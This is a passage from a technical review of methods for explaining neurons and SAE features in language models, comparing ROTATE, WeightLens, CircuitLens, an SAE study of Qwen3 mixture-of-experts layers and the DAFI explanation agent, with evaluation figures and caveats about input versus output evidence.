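Avrahamy and colleagues evaluated the channels mostly on the input side, by testing whether each channel's description predicted what activates the neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of the descriptions in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22 did. In both Llama and Gemma-2, channels did better than directions taken from an SAE (33–49%) and random directions (17–25%). But more than half of the channel descriptions in Gemma-2 failed, so an analyst should test each channel separately before adding it to an explanation.

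The comparison with other kinds of description used 150 neurons from three layers of the Llama model. For each neuron, a language model merged the descriptions of 25 channels from each of the two input vectors into two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative activations. A judge then read a text that activated the neuron, along with two descriptions, and chose the one that better explained the activation. The judge saw each pair of descriptions in both orders.

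ROTATE's descriptions beat Transluce's in 63–69% of comparisons on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. ROTATE was also compared with descriptions written from the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, plus projected tokens. The two methods nearly tied on the strongest-activating texts, but ROTATE did better on moderate activations and on text from another dataset. This is a gain for input explanations, which tend to describe only a neuron's peak activations.

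These wins concern what activates a neuron, not what it promotes. Both the channels and the projected tokens in the rival descriptions came from the input weights, and the judge received no evidence about output. The descriptions also depend on activating text. ROTATE finds the channels from weights alone, but the explainer model that named them received their strongest activating examples along with their top tokens.

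The main evidence for output weights is an ablation in which Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's output weights. They then used Patchscopes to see which words the model associated with the remaining vector. The Patchscopes prompt repeats a few words, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and the scaled vector replaces the next word's embedding. The model then tends to write words related to the vector. Removing a channel reduced the share of that channel's top 50 tokens in this text by 87–90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised the first channel's share by 14–24% on average, with large variation between cases.

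This result supports the claim that the concepts are separable within the weights, but it does not test ordinary generation. The experiment adds the vector before the first layer, scaled to hundreds of times its original length, whereas the real neuron writes to the residual stream at a later layer and in proportion to its activation. A neuron also adds all its output channels at once. If one channel raises a token's score and the rest of the neuron's output vector lowers it, the neuron may have no direct effect on that token.

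Such cancellation may be common. In 20 gate vectors from Gemma-2, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the vector's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, close to the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues present this as evidence that channels reveal tokens an ordinary list would miss. That is fair for a method meant to uncover hidden concepts, but it could mislead someone explaining the neuron's output. The analyst should look up every channel token in the full projection and list it as promoted only if the neuron as a whole gives it an unusually high score. The other tokens should be listed as unexplained until an intervention shows an effect.

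Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B provides an example of a revised explanation for a neuron with two signs. The entries below follow the paper's case study, except for the last row, which adds questions the case study leaves open.

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Activates on | Code with comparison operators, and formal text about plus and minus | Phrases about delay or duration, such as "it wasn't until 1817" |
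| Promotes | "negative" and "positive", closing brackets in code, dashes | "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" in several languages, "wait" |
| Input evidence | Texts with activations up to 2.76, and input channels about polarity | Texts with activations down to −4.53, and input channels for "until" |
| Output evidence | Three output channels with positive skew | Three output channels with negative skew; removing the first cut its tokens from about 18% to 2% of the Patchscopes text |
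| Unexplained | The tokens' scores in the full projection, and the total effect in running text | The same |

Each sign suppresses what the other promotes. Someone who ignored the sign might explain the neuron as "negation", which fits parts of both columns but doesn't cover "until" and "wait".

ROTATE searches only for directions that line up with the vocabulary, so it can't find roles such as tracking position or regulating confidence. Adding more channels will not complete the explanation of a neuron with such a role.

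### Newer systems that use output evidence

WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, describes the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer using many rarely active features. It keeps only promoted tokens that are outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. A feature without outliers therefore gets no output description, whereas taking the top 50 tokens always gives the explainer something to describe. WeightLens takes candidate input tokens from the feature's input weights and from earlier features strongly connected to it, then runs the model and discards any tokens that don't activate the feature.

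The promoted tokens have no such check. *Circuit Insights* calls them potentially noisy and makes them optional. On about 250 Gemma-2-2B features per layer, the WeightLens descriptions matched or beat descriptions based on activating text on both the quality of the test sentences they led to and how much more strongly the features activated on those sentences than on random text. They did worse on purity, which measures whether a feature activates mainly on text that fits its description, so many descriptions were probably correct but incomplete. Using GPT-4o mini to turn the tokens into a sentence made little difference.

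Only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B received a validated description. Every method scored low at predicting a feature's effect on the output, with or without promoted tokens, and scores rose only in later layers. The paper suggests that steering one transcoder feature has little effect because the model has other ways to do the same work. Neurons probably have the same problem.

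The paper's other method, CircuitLens, traces a feature's influence on the next 15 tokens the model generates. One late feature activates on "on" and certain verbs, and contributes to phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A vocabulary projection lists single tokens, so it could easily miss such phrases. Features mostly influence the first generated token, even in deep layers, but the output entry for some late neurons may need to name a phrase.

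Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined activating text and logit effects on a far larger scale in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 separate MLPs, or "experts", in each layer, eight of which process each token. They trained an SAE with about a million features on a layer's output and calculated how much each expert contributes to each feature. For 62% of the features in layer 30, exactly one expert contributed at least 20%. GPT-5.5 then explained up to 2,000 features per expert, and the explanations suggested narrow specialities, such as Java in one expert and front-end web code in another.

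An occasional wrong explanation does little harm in such a study, because a theme has to recur across many features to stand out. But Zhuo and colleagues summarise each expert with a word cloud of its explanations, without separating words about activating text from words about promoted tokens. The label "Java expert" could therefore mean that the features respond to Java code, make it more likely, or both. The 62% measures how concentrated the experts' contributions are, not how accurate the explanations are.

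DAFI, an agent that Liu and colleagues built for SAE features, is the system closest to the form proposed here. It writes an input explanation, an output explanation and a statement of how the two connect, and scores each separately. The input score also covers near misses, which are prompts on neighbouring topics that should not activate the feature. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange descriptions. DAFI used about 0.76 million language-model tokens per feature, over 150 times as many as TokenChange. The output scores measure how well a description fits the changes in logits, so they aren't comparable with the results of the steering test.

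DAFI revises only the part that failed. If prompts that fit the input explanation don't activate the feature, it narrows the explanation to the tokens that do. If the output score is low, it collects more of the affected tokens or intervenes in different prompts. If a change improves one score but lowers another, it goes back to the best earlier version. If near misses activate the feature, it adds exclusions to the explanation and builds harder near misses. Broadening the explanation may be better in that case, because the feature activated on text outside the explanation's stated scope.

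The agent can revise for up to ten rounds and keeps the version that scored best, so part of its lead over one-pass methods may come from choosing the version with the highest score. An analyst who revises this way should score the final version on new prompts. There is some reassurance from a separate test, in which Liu and colleagues used DAFI's explanations to choose which SAE features to steer with. An overall measure of steering success was 23% higher than when they didn't select features.

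A language model could easily invent a link between the input and output explanations, so "no known connection" is a better entry when the evidence supports none. Among 215 SAE features with good input and output explanations, about 64% linked two different concepts in an understandable way, such as trucks and words like "load" and "freight". For another 7%, the evidence supported no connection. One of these activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".
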